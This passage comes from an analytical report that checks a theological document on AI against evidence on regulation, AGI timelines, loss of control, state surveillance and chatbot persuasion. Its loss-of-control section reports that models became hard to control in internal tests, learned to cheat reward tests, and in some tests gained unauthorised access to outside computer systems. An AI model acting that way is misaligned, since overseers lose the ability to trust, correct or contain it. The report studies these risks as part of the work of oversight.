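| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, to the EU's AI Office on request; a public summary of the training content; serious incidents, for the riskiest models | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A public safety framework; critical safety incidents, within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
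| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework; critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European law comes closest to meeting the theologians' complaint. Under Article 92, the European Commission can ask for access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can also restrict the model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. But the Commission has to ask for access, since developers don't have to hand over their algorithms routinely, and developers can obey both American laws without showing anyone their code.

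The laws also miss many of the systems the theologians may have had in mind. Their phrase "some systems" could include a bank's credit scoring or a social network's ranking of posts. The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on loans. But an amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

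Seeing an algorithm would help an official less than the theologians seem to assume. A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, which software adjusts during training, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. An inspector also needs test results and a record of how the model has behaved in use, but companies are careful about what they share.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed a good deal to outsiders and still illustrates the problem. In a public report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable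 at any given time), calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Both versions may be accurate, but many readers of the public one would have guessed a figure well below two.

METR then examined Anthropic's research for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their work. That reason has some merit, since anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast should hesitate to publish ways of accelerating it. But it means that competition between companies helps keep the public uninformed, and a law requiring full publication could intensify the race.

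Disclosure to a public authority alone, which is all that paragraph 36 mentions, would largely avoid that problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, gives reasons for wanting more in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. If the evidence were public, scientists who gain little from faster AI could judge both the evidence and whether the evaluators had done their work properly. An official who reads the files in private can't offer the public either check.

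### The quantum mistake

The weakest technical claim in paragraph 38 is that AGI will need quantum processors. Researchers expect these processors to be much faster than ordinary chips at a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules. But training an AI model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary chips already do very well.

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican published in January 2025, gives a better account, crediting recent progress to neural networks and other computing methods, and to hardware such as specialised processors (Vatican, 2025). *Quo vadis, humanitas?* cites the same part of the note in a footnote to paragraph 37, for the difference between narrow AI and AGI. The quantum requirement seems to be the theologians' own addition.

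The mistake makes AGI look more remote than it may be. A reader who took paragraph 38 literally could stop worrying until somebody built a large quantum computer. But in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cites the proof as a sign of how powerful the unreleased models are. This kind of progress has come on conventional chips. The rest of paragraph 38 still holds, because the danger it describes comes from what AGI could do.

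### How far off is AGI?

The theologians are less sure about timing than the phrase "still far off" suggests. Later in paragraph 41, they leave open whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation". They also describe developers as trying to get from self-improving AI systems to AGI, a description that has held up well.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, the best public measure of how much AI now contributes to AI research. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the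 acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI supplies 0.8 of the second unit.

These numbers are rough. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Hardly anyone would notice a speed-up of 1.1, while at 2.9 Anthropic would make almost three years of progress in one. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

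Other tests suggest that this last limitation is serious. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) noted that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. In the same month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about what to measure and which information to put first. Unlike someone copying a program, a researcher often has to work out what success looks like.

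However, June is a long time ago in this field. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) goes furthest in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. He grants that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet a bottleneck, though METR saw no sign of one.

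Forecasters disagree by about twenty years. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a panel's views on when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile of skill in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, said 2047. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*,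 which Patel published later that month.

Patel's milestone is harder than the panel's, yet Patel expects it much sooner, so different definitions don't explain the gap. The poll's timing may explain some of it. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematics results, and the speed of progress there was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. But Erdil gave the 2040 estimate after those results, so well-informed people also disagree about how far success in mathematics will carry over to other work.

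The theologians' phrase "still far off" is a defensible guess on Erdil's median or the panel's. Yet Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that a burst of self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The phrase doesn't convey that chance, which someone planning for the future would want to know about.

### Are AI systems escaping human control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The security association ASIS summarises the report's definition of loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, and describes the risk as hypothesised. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report also raises the more immediate concern that AI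 agents act with greater independence, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does harm. Evidence published since the report is more specific.

Much of that evidence concerns Anthropic. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. If they did, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that it could mitigate the catastrophic harm. Its confidence therefore rests more on its models being safe than on its ability to restrain an unsafe one.

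In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their agreement is uncomfortable because it depends on limits that Anthropic is working hard to remove.

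METR's reviews of a separate danger, that AI will automate research, show the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. Among other faults, the report counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

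Some people who work with the newest models are more alarmed. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

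Anonymous sources who talk to a journalist about danger are probably more worried than their average colleague, and Mills gives no test results that an outsider could check. Still, these sources may know things that METR's reviewers did not. The sources and METR could both be right, because METR's low-risk ratings apply to the summer's models and the staff were talking about models in November.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" also claims in paragraph 36 that the system itself manages its "development objectives". Taken literally, this is wrong about today's models, because developers decide what to train them for. But Mills describes a related problem that is real. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, and a capable model can find ways of scoring well that its developers never intended. Developers therefore can't be sure what a model will learn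 from the rewards they choose.

This problem also casts doubt on the condition in paragraph 38 that people must first have let their own abilities weaken. A model can learn to cheat on its tests while alert, well-trained researchers watch. People who kept all their mental abilities might notice sooner, but they would still face a technical problem that nobody has solved yet.

The prediction that people will ask AI to manage the problems of AI has already come true in a modest form. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The company's *Risk Report* also has a section headed "Claude's review of this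 risk assessment".

Probably no one else could read so many records. But this doesn't yet make the process "irreversible", as the unnamed people in paragraph 38 suppose it would become. Anthropic's staff still decide what to do about the cases Claude finds, and they can check a sample by hand. They would lose that check if the models became so good at the work that people could no longer tell a good review from a bad one.

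### Can anyone slow the race?

In paragraph 41, the theologians blame the dangers of the race on a lack of caution. They say caution comes from recognising that "good always involves appropriate limits". Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and was about to join METR, blames the companies' situation more than their character. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. If Benton is right, even a company run by wise and cautious people would feel pressure to race, and the theologians' appeal to wisdom would not be enough.

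Public statements by the companies' leaders fit Benton's account. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. She also quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Although a sceptic could reply that leading companies stand to gain from rules that hold everyone in place, these leaders also decide how fast their own companies go. They would have less need of a common limit if they thought it practical to slow down alone.

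There is a serious case that people can still govern AI development. The best evidence is that they have already slowed parts of it. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after safety incidents in 2026. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, so regulators have few companies to monitor, and the European Commission can now restrict a model's access to a very large market. If METR is right that the risk from the summer's models was low, governments still have some time to act.

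This evidence is enough to reject the idea that nobody can stop AI development, but it is less reassuring about competition. The companies slowed down voluntarily, after things had gone wrong, and either could speed up again if a rival pulled ahead. Cotra wants companies to keep slowing down voluntarily when they need to, but she thinks a lasting solution will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. She says researchers don't yet know enough about the risk to write them.

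In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that, as a first step, each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, the same kind of access that employees have. Some banks similarly have government supervisors working in their offices. Anthropic has committed to giving this access whether or not its competitors follow. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the companies' employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

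METR's record partly answers the point about social ties, since its reviewers have published criticism of Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't make its supervisors leave, and only a law could give evaluators of AI companies the same security. The European Commission's power to demand access to a model is a start, but it may not cover the models that worry staff most, the ones companies don't release. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing.

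## How can AI be used for social control?

Paragraph 40 of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" is easier to test than the general claim in paragraph 39. The theologians doubt automated decisions on matters from loans to military attacks, and write that it is "unclear what biases or power systems influence the work". Bias and power are different problems. A bank's software may turn down reliable borrowers because the bank has few records of people like them, and the bank would gain by correcting the mistake. But if a government wants its software to pick out a religious minority, better data will help it find more of its members.

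"Quo vadis, humanitas?" doesn't explain how such decisions add up to control. Usually, an organisation collects data about people, links the records, scores each person and makes a decision based on the score, and people then change their behaviour because they expect to be scored again.

### Where each step fails

The most detailed recent evidence comes from China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a think-tank report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and Chinese state media. Such sources are good evidence of what officials want and what companies promise, but weaker evidence that the equipment works.

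Using AI for social control starts with collecting data about people. The Pudong district of Shanghai runs a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste violations. According to press reports from 2021, it had at least 290,000 cameras. One town in the district ordered software that would raise an alarm when crowds gather, without specifying which crowds. People can defeat this collection if they can hide from it, but hiding is difficult. During the 2022 protests against China's Covid-19 lockdowns, the authorities traced even demonstrators who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police, and warned them at home.

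Linking the records is at least as hard. A camera that recognises a face is of little use until somebody links the face to a warrant. Hangzhou's system did this in 2020, according to a Chinese police newspaper, and officers arrested a fugitive within 17 minutes. But a wrong link can put a person under suspicion everywhere because of one clerical error. In Xinjiang, early versions of the police's Integrated Joint Operations Platform misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as "high risk", while officers had orders to follow the platform without question.

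The clearest example of scoring is Shanghai's "206 System", which combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021, found that it weighed more than 50 variables in decisions such as arrest and bail. These included the alleged crime, but also the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. The developers trained it on officials' decisions in past cases, whether or not those decisions were right. China's courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so such a system has few examples of mistaken prosecutions to learn from.

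A person formally makes the decision, but some systems make it hard to disagree with their recommendations. A newer Shanghai model recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient has to explain why and send a form to a superior, whereas agreeing takes no extra paperwork. Even when disagreeing takes no extra work, people tend to trust the machine. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), an article about fraud detection in American federal agencies, treats over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable feature of how people decide under pressure.

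The last step is the hardest to measure. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial-recognition roll call flagged prisoners who seemed angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. A sensible prisoner would learn to keep a blank face, and the system would then measure self-control or acting ability instead of anger. In December 2025, Australia banned under-16s from major social media platforms. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) cites a survey in which over 60 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were still using them, and 57 per cent of those said they had manipulated the age checks. These teenagers risk very little, far less than a Uyghur in Xinjiang would by trying to fool the police.

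### A million people and a thousand targets

Scoring can go badly wrong even when the software is good. Suppose a system screens one million people to find the 1,000 who are committing a particular kind of fraud. It catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
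| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

A salesman could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, but only 990 of the 10,980 people it flags, or about 9 per cent, are targets.

If *p* is the share of targets in the population, *t* the share of targets caught and *f* the share of others wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When targets are rare, this proportion depends mainly on how *f* compares with *p*. Here *f* is 1 per cent and *p* is 0.1 per cent, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones by about ten to one.

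An agency that treats a flag as proof will therefore punish ten innocent people for every guilty one. Even if human reviewers confirm every real target and clear 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged, 999 innocent people remain on the list beside 990 targets. Running the same software again on the same data would repeat its errors, but a second, equally accurate test with independent errors would raise the share of correct flags from 9 to about 91 per cent. So an appeal is most useful when it brings new evidence, but a defendant who doesn't know what the system measured can hardly know what evidence to bring. According to Ryan and colleagues' account of the 206 System, Shanghai prosecutors give defendants the final recommendation without disclosing the data, the model or its accuracy.

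The effect on fear is less obvious. One innocent person in a hundred gets a flag, so somebody with 150 acquaintances would know, on average, one or two innocent people who were flagged. If nobody explains the flags, people have reason to avoid anything that might cause one, including legal activities. A very inaccurate system could have the opposite effect, since people who expect a flag whatever they do have less reason to obey. In this example people still have a reason to obey, because doing so cuts their chance of a flag from 99 per cent to 1 per cent.

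The share of flags that are correct also rises when a more repressive state counts more people as offenders. If a government counts 100,000 of the million as offenders, for example by making criticism of officials a crime, the same software gives 99,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, so about 92 per cent are correct.

### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, and an officer reviews each alert. The force reports in its statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that more than three million faces passed the cameras in a year, with 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is about one false alert for every 250,000 faces, a rate 2,500 times lower than in the example.

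The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025. If the arrests followed correct matches, about 99 per cent of the alerts were right. On the police's own figures, the base-rate argument fails against this use of facial recognition, though it is a good objection to many kinds of mass screening. The figures omit wanted people the cameras missed, and a stricter matching threshold reduces false alerts but usually increases misses.

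Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Even if 40 per cent of those who passed the cameras were black, chance alone would produce eight or more about once in 80 times. The police cite tests by the National Physical Laboratory that found the system balanced for ethnicity at the settings they use. Both findings could be right if the watchlist contained a high proportion of black people. A face is more likely to resemble another of the same ethnicity, so black Londoners could then receive more of the false alerts even from software that passed the test.

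The benefits of live facial recognition are harder to establish than its error rate. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, fixed cameras scanned over 470,000 passers-by and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that local crime fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

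A trial by London's rail police went much worse. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests that came directly from the technology. The most likely explanation is that few people on the watchlist passed the cameras, since one false match in half a million scans is too low an error rate for inaccuracy to have been the problem.

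A court found the Metropolitan Police's policy lawful and its safeguards effective, according to the winning side's summary of the judgment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using facial recognition until Parliament legislates, and points to a man whom officers wrongly arrested after a match. The police say there were no such arrests, but their claim covers only live alerts over a limited period, so both accounts may be true. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that Britain's data protection regulator had also urged police forces to manage their data better.

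The London figures are fairly reassuring about the theologians' worry over error, apart from the question of race, but much less so about their worry over power. The same cameras would be just as accurate if a government put protesters on the watchlist. In London, law and oversight of the list prevent that.

### Benefits and suspected fraud

Ordinary administrative decisions in welfare systems can do great damage. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. One factor in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials treated small mistakes as grounds for reclaiming the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so many parents gained little by appealing. A parliamentary inquiry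 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

The software was only partly to blame. The authority had pursued some families without it, and the model only selected people for a check. A harsh rule that officials and judges applied for years then ruined them. With a milder rule, the same biased model would still have discriminated, but a wrongly selected parent might have spent only an afternoon on paperwork.

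Explaining AI decisions remains a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) addresses the use of AI in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It finds that patients, clinicians and regulators too often can't see why a system reached a decision or whether a human properly oversaw it. The theologians have a similar doubt about automated decisions on medical care.

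### Is social control increasing?

"Freedom on the Net", by the American nonprofit Freedom House, is the best yearly measure of part of this question. It rates countries on 21 questions about internet freedom. In the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson reports that conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries between June 2025 and May 2026 and improved in eight, the sixteenth yearly decline in a row. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) point out in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates "free". Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 other countries this year, so the new edition covers fewer countries than the last.

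However, many of the year's worst developments didn't need AI. Iran cut most of its people off from the internet for about 88 days, a crude method that also deprived the authorities of online messages to monitor. Iranian telecoms companies then began selling "Internet Pro", which is closer to what paragraph 39 describes. It gives customers access to the global internet at five times the usual price if they agree to surveillance. In Russia, researchers found that many mainstream online services were checking whether users had VPNs, tools that can get around censorship. A bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April 2026 would make people prove their age through a state identity system, which would tie every social media account to a real name.

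The report also covers democracies. In the United States, federal officers extensively monitored online activists who were organising against immigration enforcement in Minnesota, though Vesteinsson doesn't attribute this surveillance to AI. The country scored 73 out of 100, unchanged after a three-point fall the year before.

People also have good reason to be careful about what they write. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) quotes the previous edition's finding that people in at least 57 of 72 countries, a record number, had faced arrest or prison for what they expressed online. A few such arrests can silence many other people, especially if they believe that software monitors everything they write.

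Good evidence about the internet therefore supports the theologians' statement that social control is increasing, but nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to AI. Even on China's courts, Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases existing threats and don't claim that it creates new kinds. Control can also decrease, as in Bangladesh, which improved more than any other country for the second year running, after an uprising removed its repressive prime minister in 2024.

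### The case for automated decisions

Software can be more consistent than people. Two judges may give very different sentences for the same offence, and in 2006 a district court in Shandong, in eastern China, adopted software to reduce this variation. An auditor can also test a program on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in nationality, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Ryan and colleagues, who severely criticize the 206 System, accept that its records of how police gathered evidence could plausibly make trials fairer.

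These are real advantages that a ban on all automated decisions would eliminate. But they depend on somebody being allowed to run the audit and publish the result. Consistency also spreads mistakes, since a biased program can harm every applicant in the country, not just those whose cases one prejudiced official handles.

### What EU law bans

The EU's AI Act tries to keep AI's benefits by sorting its uses by risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding, so courts may read the law differently.

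The ban on social scoring comes closest to paragraph 39. It covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. It applies to both companies and governments. A bank may use missed repayments to decide on a loan, but a welfare agency may not score people on unrelated data such as race or origin, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes the lawmakers' reason, that such scores may lead to "the exclusion of certain groups".

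The Act also bans predicting, based only on profiling or personality, that someone will commit a crime, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or politics. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also prohibits certain harmful forms of manipulation and systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

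Some of these bans are narrower than they sound. Panyu Prison's anger detector would fall outside the ban on reading emotions, because that ban covers only schools and workplaces, and a prison is not a workplace for its prisoners. The 206 System would fall outside the ban on predicting crime because it also weighs the alleged offence, though its use of credit history might count as social scoring.

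Most of the decisions in paragraph 40 fall into the next category, "high-risk", which the Act permits under conditions.

| Decision in paragraph 40 | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Loans and mortgages | High-risk when AI assesses a person's creditworthiness |
| Insurance | High-risk for life and health insurance |
| Medical care | High-risk when public bodies decide who is eligible, and in emergency triage |
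| Criminal cases | High-risk when AI helps judges apply the law or helps police weigh evidence |
| Reoffending | High-risk; banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Police action | Live facial recognition in public banned, with exceptions for serious cases; many other uses high-risk |
| Military attacks | Outside the Act |

The conditions address several of the failures described above. Developers must check their data for bias, keep records and design systems so that a person can overrule them. The Act also requires them to help overseers stay aware of their own tendency to trust the machine. But the July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, to December 2027 for the uses in the table and to the later date for AI built into regulated products.

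Until then, people in the EU have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. However, the AI Act exempts military and national security uses, which include some of the areas where governments have the most power and the least need to explain themselves.

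Governments can also use laws about AI as a means of control. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to deliberately spread AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. Vesteinsson reports that in May 2026 the authorities used this law to detain two online journalists, apparently because they had covered a video in which a gang made corruption allegations against the governor, who said that AI had produced it.

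## How far can AI manipulate what people believe?

In experiments, AI chatbots change people's political opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, mainly because they supply far more facts and supposed facts in the same time. Most of the change fades within months, and it is unclear how much would carry over to an election campaign. Social media feeds have a smaller effect on how people feel about their political opponents, but most users don't notice it.

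Paragraphs 42 to 46 and 68 to 70 of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* describe how digital technology can distort what people believe. They focus mainly on social media, and only paragraph 46 mentions AI. None describes a chatbot that argues with someone, although researchers have measured this danger better than any of the others.

### The document's routes to manipulation

The most familiar way to influence what people believe is through manipulated news, spread by media that "Quo vadis, humanitas?" calls "not neutral means" in paragraph 42. According to paragraph 45, people also gather in groups that "likes" have made uniform, a process the document calls "tribalisation", and come to treat anyone who disagrees as an enemy.

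Paragraph 43 adds a psychological explanation. The theologians argue that people online constantly want recognition because they have to invent an identity without the support of social roles or shared customs. Some try to win attention "by shouting or by distorting reality", and social conflicts turn into conflicts over identity. If this is right, people will spread falsehoods even when nobody pays them or tricks them into it. The argument's only source is a book on youth and identity by the psychologist Erik Erikson.

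Paragraph 44 describes dangers to the young that include cyberbullying, pornography, sexual exploitation and gambling. Most of these are harms that people do to each other through the internet and have little to do with belief. The paragraph also mentions manipulation, but the main experiments on persuasion and social media recruited adults, so they can't show how easily a chatbot or a feed could mislead a child.

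The remaining routes to manipulation are slower. Besides the narrowing of knowledge in schools and universities, the theologians worry in paragraph 46 that people who hand over calculation, reasoning and translation to technology may lose mental agility and creativity. In paragraphs 68 to 70, they argue that digital culture weakens people's memory of history, which makes it easier for others to rewrite or deny the past.

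Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing or misleading their judgement, so not every change of mind along these routes would count. Voters who change sides after hearing a sound argument have used their judgement, even if a machine made the argument.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports what was then the largest test of AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Conversations meant to persuade typically moved people's opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group.

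A conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was a smaller study and deserves less weight on this point.

Neither team found much benefit from tailoring the argument to the person. In the larger study, it added only 0.43 points on average. This fits poorly with paragraph 39, where the theologians link manipulation to the analysis of people's behaviour. However, the models had only a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A company with years of somebody's private messages might tailor arguments more effectively.

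The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of information. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive, and it beat storytelling and appeals to moral values. Extra training also helped a small model that can run on a laptop, which went from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial one, after the researchers used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. The theologians' worry about powerful interests is too narrow, because a small group with modest equipment could also build a persuasive chatbot.

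A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models with people who argue well, either professionally or competitively.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
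| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After they lost, 43 of them practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They improved slightly, but this could be due to chance. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

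The AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

### Argument or manipulation?

Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Making more claims might persuade people because each one adds a little evidence, or because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to them, and either would be ordinary persuasion. But people might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, which would come close to bypassing their judgement.

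The data from Hackenburg and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, but one result hints that people were thinking. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, yet the opinions AI changed lasted at least as well as those human persuaders changed.

The evidence that chatbots mislead people is clearer. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when told to supply information and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. The AI would then make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30 per cent) would be inaccurate. The average conversation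 had fewer than six claims, of which about one (16 per cent) was inaccurate.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs out of good ones. But a mistake can mislead people as much as a lie, and listeners are poor at catching either. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were inaccurate.

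AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, and other research in which it persuaded people to adopt them. They also found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Much ordinary political advocacy is misleading, so a fairly accurate chatbot could leave voters better informed. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. These benefits would add to those the theologians acknowledge in paragraph 42, which credits the media with encouraging active citizenship and giving people more direct political information.

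### From a paid survey to an election

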